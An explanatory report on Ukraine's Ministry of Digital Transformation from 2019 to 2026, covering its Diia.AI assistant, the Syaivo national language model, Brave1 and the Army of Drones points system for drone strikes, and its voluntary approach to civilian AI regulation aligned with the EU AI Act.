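# Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation: AI rules and wartime military AI, 2019 to 2026

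## The ministry, its leaders and its own AI services, 2019 to 2026

Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation (Mintsyfra) runs the country's online public services and writes its AI policy. It chose to regulate civilian AI slowly, with voluntary tools first and a law modelled on the European Union's AI Act later, but left military AI outside the planned national rules. From 2022 it also ran drone programmes and co-founded Brave1, a state body that funds defence technology. Mykhailo Fedorov led the ministry from 2019 to January 2026, and Oksana Ferchuk has led it since July 2026.

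President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's first government created the ministry in 2019. Zelenskyy had promised a "state in a smartphone", in which people could deal with officials without queues, paperwork or bribes. The ministry replaced a State Agency for E-Governance, which had ranked below the ministries whose registers it needed to connect. Fedorov, then 28, had run the digital side of Zelenskyy's election campaign. The ministry's best-known product is Diia, an app and web portal launched in 2020. Ukrainians use it to carry digital documents such as passports and driving licences, and to pay fines, order certificates or register a business. The ministry's *Our goal is to launch AI in the Diia app*, a summary of an October 2025 interview, reports more than 22 million users a year for the app and 6 million for the portal.

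Besides Diia, the ministry was responsible for the technology industry, which helps explain why it took charge of AI. Muravskyi reports in *Ukrainian government appoints acting minister of digital transformation* that Oleksandr Borniakov, who has worked at the ministry since it opened, developed Diia.City, a special legal framework for technology companies. So when the government wanted an AI policy, the ministry already dealt with the companies that policy would affect.

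The ministry drafted that policy, the Concept for the Development of Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine, and the Cabinet of Ministers approved it on 2 December 2020. The Concept covers the period to 2030 and lists the fields in which the state should promote AI: education, science, the economy, cybersecurity, information security, defence, public administration, justice and legal regulation. It groups defence with the civilian fields, and the split between civilian and military AI came later. In Ukrainian practice, a "concept" gives direction to government bodies but places no duties on companies. The ministry had to turn the Concept into tasks and coordinate them, and in May 2021 the cabinet adopted an action plan for 2021 to 2024.

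The Concept predates the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which has since shaped Ukrainian planning. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and places heavy duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These providers must manage risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Chatbots and deepfakes carry lighter disclosure duties, and most other systems carry almost none. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Ukraine has been a candidate for EU membership since June 2022. To join, it must bring its law into line with all EU law, including the Act, though it can choose the timing and the route.

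### From Fedorov to Ferchuk

Parliament released Fedorov from the digital ministry on 13 January 2026 and made him defence minister the next day. The cabinet made Borniakov acting digital minister, and he stayed in that role for six months.

Fedorov's time at the Ministry of Defence was just as short. On 14 July 2026 parliament dismissed Prime Minister Yulia Svyrydenko by 258 votes to 1, which under Ukrainian law also removed the whole cabinet, according to The Insider's *Fedorov's ouster, protests, and a clash with the General Staff*. The next day Zelenskyy announced that Fedorov would not be in the new government. On 16 July parliament approved a cabinet under Serhii Koretskyi, the former head of the state energy company Naftogaz.

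Zelenskyy's stated reason for ousting Fedorov was the minister's conflict with General Oleksandr Syrskyi, then commander-in-chief. He held both sides responsible and told reporters, "If the sides can't resolve an issue, I will have to resolve it" (Kullab and Novikov, 2026, *Ukrainians protest Zelenskyy's ouster of his popular defense minister*). *Zelensky vs Fedorov* (Nieczypor, 2026), an analysis for the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, gives a second official reason, the allegedly slow reform of mobilisation.

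Fedorov said that Syrskyi and the General Staff blocked him. After an audit of the Ministry of Defence, he had proposed that Zelenskyy dismiss both Syrskyi and the chief of the General Staff, but Zelenskyy refused. Fedorov agreed to work with Syrskyi anyway, but said the military leadership then stopped approving his initiatives. One of his examples was a plan for centres of expertise in military technology, which the General Staff would not approve. He eventually gave the president an ultimatum. Syrskyi did not answer the accusations in public, but thanked Fedorov and wished him well.

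Part of the quarrel was over Fedorov's wish to judge military operations exclusively by what digital battlefield systems recorded. His critics replied that this subordinated command to algorithms and ignored the realities of the front. He had also changed how the state buys drones. According to Nieczypor, the General Staff used to pick the models, but from March 2026 it could set only technical specifications, and purchases were based on recorded combat performance. Nieczypor thinks the main motives for the dismissal were resistance from manufacturers and officers who had profited from the old system and Zelenskyy's wish to remove a rival. In a June poll by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology, 50 percent of respondents trusted Fedorov and 21 percent did not, which put him ahead of the president. *Consolidating presidential power* (2026), from the Polish Institute of International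 Affairs (PISM), also treats future elections as a key motive. Both analyses appeared within days of the dismissal and infer the motive from circumstances.

Miroshnychenko (2026), the editor of a Ukrainian defence-industry outlet, is more critical of Fedorov's record. In the opinion article *Shells, stalled contracts, and no armor for wounded*, Miroshnychenko argues that Fedorov left the industry's chronic problems unsolved, partly because of his own mistakes and partly because of resistance from the system and a lack of time. Miroshnychenko also argues that Fedorov's signature reform, the move to public tenders, was close to derailing by August. Both accounts could be true, since a reform can threaten the right people and still work badly.

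Several thousand people protested in Kyiv and other cities on 16 July, and the Kyiv protests continued the next day. Colonel Pavlo Yelizarov, deputy commander of the air force, resigned over the dismissal. Mykhailo Drapatyi, then commander of the Joint Forces, publicly backed Fedorov's reforms and confirmed that many decisions had gone through "in spite of the system". Fedorov did not get the post back. Yevhen Khmara, previously acting head of the security service, became acting defence minister, and the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine announced on 19 August that parliament had approved him with 312 votes. By 6 December 2026 Drapatyi had replaced Syrskyi as commander-in-chief (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine's military losses fell by 25% over past 4 months*).

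Ferchuk became digital minister on 16 July. She moved in the opposite direction to Fedorov, coming from the Ministry of Defence, where she had been an adviser since 2022 and deputy minister for digital development since July 2025. Before the war she held senior posts in telecoms, at the delivery company Nova Poshta and at an electronic procurement platform, according to Censor.NET's *Rada appoints Deputy Defence Minister Ferchuk to head Digital Transformation Ministry* (2026). It is unclear who chose her. In Ekonomichna Pravda's *Знала Арахамію ще до війни* (2026), an interview three weeks into the job, she repeatedly declined to say who had offered her the post. Fedorov had said that nobody discussed it with him. She kept his deputies and the existing strategy, so policy did not change at first.

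### The AI programme and its targets

The ministry develops AI products as well as AI policy. Its projects fall under WINWIN, Ukraine's innovation strategy to 2030, and since early 2025 it has had a unit that builds AI products for government, the WINWIN AI Center of Excellence. The main target is a place in the world's top three by 2030, though the official wording varies. The ministry's AI portal, *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine*, refers to the top three countries for "AI integration and implementation". Sud.ua's *Ukraine Plans to Integrate AI into Government Bodies by 2030* (2026) gives a narrower target, AI in the public sector. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI Factory sets course for global top 3 by 2030* (2025) describes the aim as leadership in AI technology itself, a much harder goal. Only the public-sector version has an obvious measure, an index by the consultancy Oxford Insights.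 The ministry's *A year of AI-driven transformation* (2026) reports that Ukraine rose 13 places in that index in a year, but doesn't give the rank it reached.

The ministry meant to finish a national AI strategy running to 2030 by the end of 2025, according to Tech.eu's *Ukraine launches AI Factory and national LLM to secure digital sovereignty* (2025). An update to Werner's *Ukrainian Minister Releases AI Roadmap* (2023), a post on an AI auditing company's blog, reported that a draft was in public consultation in January 2026. The draft covered state-controlled computing infrastructure, national models and closer alignment with the EU AI Act. In February the ministry still planned to present the strategy later that year.

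### Diia.AI

The most visible working product is Diia.AI, an assistant that the ministry opened on the Diia portal in September 2025 and describes as the first in the world to deliver government services inside a chat. When a citizen requests a document such as an income certificate, the assistant fills in the data and sends the document to the citizen's email and portal account. The income certificate was the only service available at launch, according to the President of Ukraine's *The Ministry of Digital Transformation Team Presented New Digital Service Projects* (2025). The assistant could only give advice on other requests.

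By 29 September, more than 35,000 people had tried Diia.AI, and citizens had used it to obtain just over 1,000 certificates in its first days, according to figures Fedorov gave in Glavnoe.in.ua's *Diia.AI Becomes the World's First State AI Assistant* (2025). The number of users passed 200,000 by February 2026 and 350,000 by the spring, with about two million messages. In May 2026 the ministry added an AI agent to the mobile app, where most of Diia's users are, and about three million people used it in the first month to get official extracts and pay fines. Ferchuk (2026), in *Створюємо технологічне майбутнє під час війни*, a column on the ministry's previous 100 days, says that Diia.AI helped 3.7 million citizens in three months.

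These are the ministry's own counts, and they mix people who asked a question with people who received a service. The jump in May is still too large to be a result of how people were counted. A separate AI consultant handles Diia's customer support. The ministry says the consultant resolves more than 90 percent of inquiries, across more than 165 services, in about five seconds each.

At launch, Diia.AI ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model in Google's Vertex AI cloud. This got the service to the public quickly but left the state dependent on a foreign company's model and servers. Much of the rest of the ministry's programme is meant to reduce that dependence.

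### Syaivo, the national language model

In June 2025 the ministry and Kyivstar, a Ukrainian mobile operator, signed a memorandum to create a national large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Kyivstar hires the team, builds the model and pays for it. The ministry coordinates experts, helps prepare training data and sets the ethical framework, as Ekonomichna Pravda's *"Сяйво" не зійшло за графіком* (2026) explains. Diia users later voted to call the model Syaivo, meaning "radiance".

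The team builds Syaivo by further training Gemma, a family of models whose weights (the numbers that training produces) Google lets anyone download, on Ukrainian material. This matters for sovereignty because, unlike with Gemini, Ukraine can run a Gemma-based model on its own machines, and Google cannot switch it off. Sources differ on which version of Gemma the team uses. dev.ua's *The Ukrainian language model "Syayvo" has begun to be tested* names Gemma 3, while Ekonomichna Pravda's *Мінцифри планує відкрити публічний доступ до національної LLM "Сяйво"* (2026) names Gemma 4.

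The team first trains a small four-billion-parameter model to try out the whole process, from training to grading answers, because mistakes on a large model cost much more. It then trains the large model meant for wider use. The small model reached closed testing in June 2026. Panels of more than 70 specialists assess Syaivo on language, culture and history, ethics and law, and science and technology, according to InternetUA's *Від "Дії" до "Мрії"* (2026).

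Data has been the main difficulty. The team is collecting material from about 90 state bodies, universities, media and other institutions, and the state archives alone supplied more than 10 terabytes, some of it still on paper. In November 2026 the developers were still looking for volunteers to compare machine-read text with the original scans and correct errors, as InternetUA's *Українців запрошують долучитися до навчання національної мовної моделі «Сяйво»* (2026) reported.

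The schedule has slipped repeatedly. The partners first promised a version by December 2025, then an open test in late spring 2026, then completion by mid-November. In August Ferchuk gave new dates, which the ministry repeated in October: a test version by the end of December 2026 and public release in January 2027. As of early December, the public cannot use Syaivo.

Syaivo's purpose is also unsettled. Digital State UA's *Ukraine's Bold AI Bet*, an official account of a partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, promised that all AI services in Diia would run on a sovereign model. InternetUA also lists Diia.AI among the services that Syaivo will support. But when Ekonomichna Pravda asked Ferchuk whether people would use the model through the app or through a separate interface, she said she did not think it would be connected with Diia. She may have meant only the interface, but if she meant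 the model itself, Diia.AI will continue to depend on Google.

### AI Factory

AI Factory is the ministry's project for state computing infrastructure on which a sovereign model could run. It uses NVIDIA hardware and keeps all data inside Ukraine. The OECD's database of national AI policies lists the Diia assistant and an AI tutor for the school platform Mriia as the project's first planned services, with defence, medicine and research to follow.

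The first version is small. Procurement papers that dev.ua examined call for four computing nodes with graphics processors, divided between two complexes, and the outlet expected delays. Four nodes can serve a chat assistant, but training a large model usually takes many more. In June 2026 the ministry still described AI Factory as under way. On 28 October Ferchuk announced a tender for private investors to build a large AI data centre in Ukraine, according to NV's *Ukraine's Digital Transformation Ministry to build major AI data center* (2026). The centre is still only a plan, but Ferchuk said it would let researchers and state engineers work with models that process sensitive state and defence data.

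### Teaching people to use AI

Training has had less attention than infrastructure. In May 2025 the ministry launched a series of AI trainings for civil servants with Google. It also has a free online learning platform for the general public, Diia.Education. Glavnoe.in.ua's *Ukraine launches Diia.AI, the world's first national AI agent for public services* reported that in spring 2026 the ministry named AI tools for this platform as a priority, though at that point it had only announced them.

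## Buying drones and funding inventors, 2022 to 2026

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, the Ukrainian army had too few small drones and too few people who could fly them. A military drone trainer told the Kyiv Independent that the idea that every battalion needed drone operators was recent. On 1 July 2022 the ministry, the General Staff and UNITED24, the president's fundraising platform, announced the Army of Drones, a programme to buy, repair and replace drones and train pilots. UNITED24's *Ukraine Raises an Army of Drones* (2022) set a first goal of 200 reconnaissance drones.

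Donations paid for the first purchases. Supporters sent money through UNITED24 to a Ministry of Defence account or donated their own drones, which the organisers called "dronating", according to TechUkraine's *Ukraine Launched The Army Of Drones Project* (2022). The first contracts, worth UAH 260.5 million, covered 78 Matrice multicopters as well as Warmate attack drones and FlyEye reconnaissance drones, according to Espreso's *Drone Army* (2022). Ukrinform's *Army of Drones project receives more than 470 UAVs* reported that by August donors had given about UAH 855 million (roughly $23 million) and the programme had received 472 drones.

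Drone operator training started with 150 people at a private drone school in July 2022. By September 2023 the ministry counted 10,000 trained operators, plus 3,354 from a second intake, according to Rubryka's *Ukraine's "Army of Drones" initiative trained another 3,000 combat operators in July* (2023).

The fundraiser grew into a state programme to develop Ukraine's own drone production. UNITED24 says production and procurement in 2023 were 100 times the 2022 level, though the 2022 level was very low. The first contracts had gone to foreign manufacturers, but buying on the new scale required a domestic industry, which in 2023 consisted mostly of small workshops and startups.

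### Brave1

The government launched Brave1 on 26 April 2023 to connect these companies with the army. Its chief executive, Andrii Hrytseniuk, described its origins in *За рік на Brave1 Market було продано дронів на понад 35 млрд*, a July 2026 interview with РБК-Україна. The founders were the digital ministry, the Ministry of Defence, the ministries for the economy and strategic industries, and the National Security and Defence Council. They saw a fragmented industry in which each part of the defence forces worked with its own manufacturers and no manufacturer could talk to every unit. As a result, a good invention might never spread beyond the brigade that knew its maker.

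A developer registers a project with Brave1, and military experts judge whether it would be useful at the front. If they approve, Brave1 can help with testing, introduce the developer to investors and award a grant. Grants range from UAH 500,000 to UAH 8 million, or about $11,000 to $180,000, depending on how close to finished the technology should be when the funded work ends. Brave1 also runs competitions for solutions to particular problems.

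Hrytseniuk concedes that the grants are negligible compared with what the state spends on finished weapons. But if a grant makes a weapon cheaper or more effective, the gain multiplies when the army buys thousands.

At first Brave1 funded ideas of almost any kind. It later dropped fields that no longer needed early funding and concentrated on those the market had neglected. One of these was remote piloting. Pilots often sat next to their ground stations and antennas, where an enemy drone could find them, so Brave1 promoted equipment that lets them fly their drones from a distant bunker. Hrytseniuk says remote piloting is now standard for interceptor drones. By mid-2026 the priorities included missiles launched from drones, defences against glide bombs, and laser air defence.

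Brave1 funds the industry and also helps write its rules. By Hrytseniuk's count, it has helped change more than 50 cabinet resolutions and six laws, and its staff wrote the law that removed VAT from imported ground robots. In August 2026 Iryna Zabolotna, Brave1's operations director, told 24 Kanal that it worked with more than 2,500 companies on over 5,000 developments. Many of those projects may never reach the front.

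Since July 2025, foreign manufacturers have had their own testing scheme, Test in Ukraine. A company sends its product and trains Ukrainian soldiers online. The soldiers try the product in combat, and the company gets a report on its performance. Brave1 also has joint programmes with allies, including a €20 million one with Norway, according to Digital State UA. In November 2025, NATO and Ukraine announced UNITE–Brave NATO, a competition for projects that pair Ukrainian companies with companies from member states.

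### From a strike to a delivery

Better drones still had to reach the crews who would use them best. The points system, officially the Army of Drones Bonus, began as a pilot in August 2024 to send more equipment to units that could prove results. Early on, units could turn their points into cash and shop for themselves. Brave1 Market, an online weapons catalogue, opened in April 2025, and that August the government tied the points to it. The process now runs as follows:

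1. A crew strikes a target and films it. It normally needs two videos, one from the attacking drone and one from a second drone that shows the result.
2. The unit uploads the footage to Delta, the military's battlefield information system.
3. Analysts in Kyiv check the footage, decide whether the crew hit or destroyed the target, and credit the points.
4. An authorised member of the unit chooses equipment on Brave1 Market and confirms the order.
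5. The order passes to DOT-Chain Defence, a system run by the Defence Procurement Agency, and the manufacturer delivers directly to the unit.
6. The supplier, the unit's commander and the agency sign an acceptance certificate, and the Ministry of Defence pays.

The digital ministry and Brave1 handle everything up to the order, and the agency, which belongs to the Ministry of Defence, handles the rest, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *How the military can obtain equipment through DOT-Chain Defence*. Units receive equipment bought with points in addition to their normal supply. In September 2025 the cabinet gave the programme just over UAH 2 billion (about $50 million) in unspent income tax from the pay of soldiers and police, according to the ministry's *Government allocates over UAH 2 billion to Ministry of Defence*.

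### What a strike is worth

The cabinet approves the point values. The fullest published list is in *Ukraine's Drone Point Competition Has Awarded $96 Million In Gear To Operators* (JL, 2025), a repost of a New York Times article by Kim Barker and Oleksandra Mykolyshyn. The earlier values in the table come from that article, UNITED24 Media and *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified* (Shevko, 2025).

| Target | Points, October 2025 | Earlier values |
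|---|---|---|
| Soldier killed | 12 | 2 at launch, 6 from October 2024 |
| Soldier wounded | 8 | |
| Drone pilot killed | 25 | 3.2 in June 2025, according to an army officer |
| Drone pilot wounded | 15 | |
| Soldier captured with a drone's help | 120 | |
| Tank destroyed | 40 | 40 in April 2025 |
| Tank damaged | 20 | 20 in April 2025 |
| Rocket launcher destroyed | up to 70 | up to 50 in April 2025 |

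Sources disagree on some details of how many points a soldier was worth. Shevko puts the starting value at 3. The New York Times dates the rise to 12 to May 2025, but Brave1 still gave the value as 6 in a statement for the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* that summer. The government clearly raised the reward, though, after Russia had begun to keep its vehicles back and send men forward in ones, twos and threes, on foot or by motorbike.

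Under the October 2025 values, a unit that destroyed one tank (40 points), killed one drone pilot (25) and five other soldiers (60), and wounded two more (16) would earn 141 points. Robert Brovdi, commander of Ukraine's drone forces, gave catalogue prices in a June 2025 video: 1.3 points for a basic attack drone, 4.5 for one with a thermal camera and 43 for a Vampire, a bomber that carries up to 15 kilograms. At those prices, the unit could order three Vampires (129 points), two thermal drones (9) and two basic ones (2.6), with 0.4 points left.

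Brovdi's former brigade, the Birds of Magyar, did this on a far larger scale, exchanging the more than 25,000 points it earned in May 2025 for 600 Vampires. Укрінформ's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026) equates the National Guard's 1.7 million points with $195 million, which suggests that a point was worth about $115 by November 2026.

The state has since made the point values secret, according to *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026), a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, but it still announces some changes. Units can also earn points for reconnaissance, laying mines, evacuating the wounded and carrying supplies with ground robots. In 2026 the Ministry of Defence added snipers, mobile air-defence crews and army aviation to the system, and a multiplier for innovative uses of drones, according to its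 *Updated e-Points system*. The latest revision, in early December 2026, concerns Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5 drones. Shooting one down with light air defences now earns five times as many points as downing an ordinary propeller-driven Shahed, according to Bondarenko's *В пять раз больше мотивации* (2026).

### The claimed results

Nearly all the figures on the programme's results come from officials who run it. Fedorov said in April 2026 that about 95 percent of drone units had joined and that the system had delivered more than 181,000 items since January, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine turned combat into currency*. Delo.ua's *За рік роботи маркетплейсу Brave1 Market військові замовили зброї на один мільярд* reported in August that units had used points to order $1 billion worth of equipment in the market's first year.

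Three months later, Mukhina (2026), in *What do front-line units pick most*, put total orders above $2 billion. This total probably includes purchases made without points, because orders made with points were running at about UAH 5 billion (some $110 million) a month, too little to add a second billion dollars in three months.

Delivery has become much faster. In June 2025 Captain Oksana Rubanyak, who commands a drone company, told Shevko that her unit had been waiting since January for drones it had earned. After the August redesign, the Ministry of Defence reported an average delivery time of 10 days, and Mukhina says items in stock take about eight days. Some commanders still complained of slow deliveries that October.

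Casualty claims are harder to judge. Ukrainian officials said participating teams killed or wounded 18,000 Russian soldiers in September 2025, double the figure for October 2024. The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes 'viral'* (2025) attributes the increase partly to the doubled reward for infantry. But Russia was also sending more men forward on foot, and the number of participating units had risen from 95 in August to 400, so the figures don't show how much of the increase the reward caused.

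Defence officials claimed that drones killed or put out of action more than 35,200 Russian soldiers in April 2026. Emil Kastehelmi of the Finnish military analysis organisation Black Bird Group told The Washington Post that such reports do not separate the dead from the wounded, some of whom may return to fight. The video requirement makes these counts better than guesses, but outsiders cannot check the videos.

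The videos also show which weapons work, where and against what. Fedorov calls this "the mathematics of war" and told the BBC that officials make decisions based on the data.

### Chasing points

If rewards influence which targets crews choose, badly set values will lead them to the wrong ones. Under the early values, Shevko reports, some crews chased armoured vehicles while Russian infantry came dangerously close. Drone commanders argued about this at monthly meetings led by Syrskyi, then commander-in-chief, and the value of a soldier went up. Oleksandr Karpiuk, an officer and drone pilot, later made the opposite complaint, that crews earned up to 12 points for an infantryman but 3.2 for a skilled enemy drone operator, who was far more dangerous to Ukrainian troops. By October the operator was worth 25 points. Officials do respond to such objections, but only after crews have spent months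 following the old values.

Adjusting the point values does not help crews who cannot prove their hits. Crews who fly drones 10 or 15 kilometres behind Russian lines often have no second drone to film the result, so their strikes earn no points. A soldier named Dymytro told the BBC that units wasted time claiming each other's hits and struck disabled vehicles again for extra points. Shevko also describes units that kept intelligence from neighbouring units.

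Colonel Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands the Achilles drone regiment, blames a minority of selfish commanders for this. He told The Guardian that crews sometimes receive orders to hit low-value targets because the battle requires it, and that they carry them out.

The system favors strong units by design. Units need drones to earn more drones, and Denys N., a pilot in the 152nd Jaeger Brigade, compared the system to football's Premier League, where a team that starts without good equipment never catches up. Fedorov spoke approvingly of a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which units that kill more infantry get more drones to kill more infantry. In his view, equipment should go where it does the most damage, and weaker units can learn from those at the top of the public leaderboard.

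The harm to weaker units is limited because most equipment still comes through other channels. Shevko reports that in many units only 20 percent of drones come from the points programme. Even so, in June 2026 Fedorov, by then defence minister, acknowledged that supply was uneven between brigades. He and the General Staff announced a guaranteed monthly minimum of drones for units, the "Basic Level", with deliveries from July, according to DSnews. He did not blame the points system, but the guarantee gives poorly equipped units the starting stock that Denys N. said they lacked.

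Fedorov told Shuster (2025), in *WAR GAMES*, that he wanted "to gamify" the war. Some of the soldiers who benefit from the system are uneasy about it. Stun, a drone commander in Achilles, said in the New York Times article, "It's a brutal game — human lives turned into points." Dymytro said the system came from the habit of turning everything, even death, into profit. Asked whether it was dehumanising, Fedorov replied, "What is inhumane is starting a full-scale war in the 21st century." He told The Guardian that setting the values felt like technical work and involved little emotion.

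That reply justifies killing enemy soldiers in a war of defence, which few critics dispute. They worry about how the scoring affects the people who fight. The point values create conflicting incentives. Crews have a strong reason to accept a surrender, because a prisoner earns them ten times as many points as a dead soldier, since Ukraine needs prisoners to exchange. But a death earned 12 points in 2025 and a wound only 8, which could give a crew a reason to strike a wounded man again.

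### Drone Line

Drone Line, a project launched in February 2025, strengthened selected units directly, whereas the points system made units compete for rewards. According to the Warsaw think tank OSW (2025), it brought together the five most effective drone assault units, including the Birds of Magyar. Its purpose is to keep a belt 10 to 15 kilometres deep along the front under constant drone attack, so that Russian troops cannot cross it without heavy losses. Earlier drone programmes had mostly equipped individual units, but Drone Line was meant to combine their work into a continuous defence. Fedorov later said that more than 1,000 crews had joined and that they were hitting one in four targets on the battlefield.

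The project also widened the gap between units by design. The Birds of Magyar led the points ranking in September 2025, and Achilles, which was helping to build the same line, came sixth.

### Who runs the programmes now

Brave1 still belongs to the digital ministry, now under Ferchuk, and works closely with the Ministry of Defence, as Zabolotna told 24 Kanal a month after Fedorov's dismissal. Control of the points system has shifted. In the August 2025 redesign, Fedorov assigned Brave1 to check strikes and left policy with the digital ministry, according to UNN's *Drones, EW, and NRK for hit targets*. The Ministry of Defence began announcing the changes after he became defence minister in January 2026, and it has continued since he left, for example with the December rule on jet drones under Yevhen Khmara. The Defence Procurement Agency still signs the contracts with manufacturers.

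In August 2026, Brave1 Market began letting units order drones built for a particular task, with a choice of camera, communications and payload, according to Delo.ua's *Військові зможуть замовляти дрони під конкретні завдання через Brave1 Market*. Fedorov, who continues to campaign from outside government, said in September that drones accounted for 95 percent of battlefield strikes and called for an "Army of Robots", Thomas (2026) reported in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*.

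## Rules for civilian AI, 2023 to 2026

On 6 October 2023, less than six months after Brave1's launch, the ministry published its roadmap for civilian AI. The roadmap planned voluntary tools first and then a law based on the EU AI Act, which the EU was still negotiating. The ministry called this a bottom-up approach because it started with small, non-binding steps.

The roadmap aimed to protect people from the risks of AI, keep Ukrainian companies competitive and bring in EU standards. In the ministry's announcement, *Artificial intelligence regulation in Ukraine* (2023), Borniakov, then deputy minister, said that codes of conduct and published recommendations would build a culture of self-regulation.

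The ministry set out its reasoning in June 2024 in the *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Ukraine*, a consultation document with no legal force. The paper allotted two to three years to the first stage and excluded the defence sector from the planned rules.

### The case for waiting

Ukraine had no experience of regulating AI, and the ministry thought an early law would probably be a bad one. Most digital laws extend older ones. E-commerce law grew out of trade law, and data protection law once dealt with paper files. The ministry saw no older law to extend to modern AI, so it thought Ukraine should let other countries regulate first and make the early mistakes. This argument is only partly convincing, because the harms that the white paper describes include unfair decisions about jobs, loans and state aid, where discrimination is much older than AI.

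Lack of money was a more serious obstacle. The ministry argued that AI rules need a regulator with the power to stop a harmful practice quickly, because a system can go on harming people while a court considers the first complaint. Britain planned to spend £10 million just to prepare its existing regulators for AI. Ukraine, at war, could not afford even a proportionate sum, and it was short of qualified staff. Without a regulator, the state would be unable to find most offenders, so the threat of fines would have little effect.

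The ministry also said that the industry is oriented toward foreign markets. In a survey of 219 AI companies working in Ukraine, 57 percent had their headquarters in another country, though the location of a company's headquarters is weak evidence of where it sells. Companies that sell in the EU must meet the Act's requirements anyway, and many find it cheaper to follow EU standards everywhere than to adapt a product to each market, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. But even if the ministry is right about exports, that is a reason to copy the EU Act rather than wait, because exporters would lose little from a Ukrainian law that repeated duties they already had.

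In April 2024, EU officials told Ukraine and Moldova that they could not leave AI unregulated until accession, when the EU AI Act would apply to them directly. Each country had to write the Act into national law beforehand and have a supervisory body in place by the day it joined. The officials set no dates for particular provisions, and the ministry took this as permission to introduce the Act in parts.

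A company that ignores voluntary rules breaks no law, so people can be left unprotected until binding rules take effect. The ministry concedes in the white paper that recommendations cannot replace binding rules, but says it has no better tool for now. It also points out that existing laws still apply to AI, a point the International Bar Association's *Regulation of artificial intelligence* repeated in March 2026. Ukrainian data protection law, for instance, gives people a right to protection from automated decisions that have legal consequences for them.

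That reply conflicts with the ministry's case for a regulator. If courts are too slow to protect people under a future AI law, they are also too slow under the current data protection law. By the ministry's reasoning, someone whom a bank's algorithm wrongly refuses a loan has a legal right but a poor way to enforce it.

The shortage of money justified delaying the full Act, which requires technical files and inspections, but it is a weaker argument against a short law. For example, Ukraine could have adopted the Act's few outright bans first and given an existing body the power to enforce them. The EU's flexibility on timing allowed this. Legislation also had some public support. In a Kantar survey that the ministry cites, 45 percent of Ukrainians wanted an AI law, 14 percent opposed one and the rest were undecided.

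The ministry gave the public three months to comment on the white paper and promised a final version that would serve as an agreed guide for the state and business. The ministry's later descriptions of the policy include the same two stages and most of the same tools, so the consultation did not change the basic design.

### What the first stage produced

The planned tools were meant to work together, starting with a human rights assessment. For example, the developer of a program that ranks job applicants would answer questions about how it could affect people's rights, and the answers would produce a rating of low, medium or high impact. The program would probably not get a low rating, because it could learn prejudice from past hiring decisions. The developer could then apply to the regulatory sandbox, where experts would check the program against all the requirements expected in the future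 law. If the sandbox had no room, a legal advice platform would recommend changes based on the assessment, and the company's own lawyers or a law firm working for free would help make them.

For the assessment, the ministry chose to adapt HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for judging an AI system's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. *Regulation*, a page on the ministry's AI portal, schedules a pilot for 2023 to 2024 and the adaptation for 2024 to 2026. *White Paper on AI Regulation in Ukraine* (2025), the ministry's entry in the OECD's policy database, still listed the adaptation as a current task in December 2025. By June 2026 the ministry had held a series of workshops to teach the method, according to dev.ua's *In 2026, the Ministry of Digital Affairs plans to develop a law*, but the workshops do not show whether HUDERIA has made any product safer.

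In its first year, the ministry's AI sandbox received 90 applications, and 15 products passed an audit by 23 experts, dev.ua reports. It opened roughly on schedule, as the ministry had planned to launch it in 2025 or 2026. The ministry wanted it to favour products with a medium or high impact on human rights, as well as small companies and startups. The totals don't include how many of the 15 products were risky or what their developers had to change. The sandbox was also meant to give officials practice in judging AI products before they have to regulate them, and 15 audits are a reasonable start on that.

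Voluntary labelling was meant to work like the list of ingredients on food. Developers would fill in a web form about a system's training data, its algorithms and the range of decisions it can make, disclosing as much as they chose. The form would then generate a label for the developer's website. The label would certify only that the developer had disclosed something about the system, not that the system was safe. Labelling and the legal advice platform are missing from the ministry's December 2025 list of first-stage tools and from the achievements it presented in June 2026, so they seem to have had a lower priority than the sandbox.

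The first stage has produced more written recommendations than anything else. The first set for a particular sector was for the media. By the end of 2025 the ministry had also published guidelines for developers, universities, schools, civil servants, advertisers and people who work with intellectual property, and it was preparing others for courts, lawyers and recruiters. There were 11 sets by June 2026. In September the ministry added advice on using AI safely for psychological support. It has also issued guidance for scientists, under which an AI system can never be a co-author, according to the Cabinet of Ministers. *AI laws and regulation in Ukraine*, a guide from the law firm CMS, notes that such official materials are not binding. They are still useful to an editor or a teacher who wants to act responsibly and doesn't know how.

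The tool aimed most directly at ordinary users was a complaints scheme. A user who believed that an AI service had violated their rights would write to a trusted Ukrainian organisation. If the organisation agreed that the service had broken its own terms of use, it would forward the complaint to the company, which would prioritise it. The ministry borrowed this idea from the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. It reached preliminary agreements with two Ukrainian NGOs, Digital Security Lab and the Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law.

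The scheme also needed the companies to agree. The ministry calculated that agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Google would cover about 84 percent of possible human rights violations, because those four held 84 percent of the market for generative AI models and platforms. But market share is a poor measure of harm, since the scheme would not reach a bank's credit-scoring model or an employer's hiring program, although the white paper gives lending and hiring as examples of dangerous uses. Nearly two years later, in March 2026, the International Bar Association still described the partnership with platforms as a ministry proposal.

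### The voluntary commitments

In December 2024, Ukrainian technology companies began signing a code of conduct on the ethical use of AI. The ministry had offered to draft such a code if the industry asked for one. It relied on reputation to enforce the code, since breaking a public commitment would embarrass a company. Fourteen companies signed, including the writing assistant Grammarly, the software developer MacPaw, the IT services company SoftServe and the ride-hailing service Uklon.

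By June 2026 the signatories had set up an organisation for the ethical use of AI, which the ministry called the first of its kind in Ukraine. The ministry had said in the white paper that it did not want to create a self-regulatory body from above, and the companies formed this one themselves.

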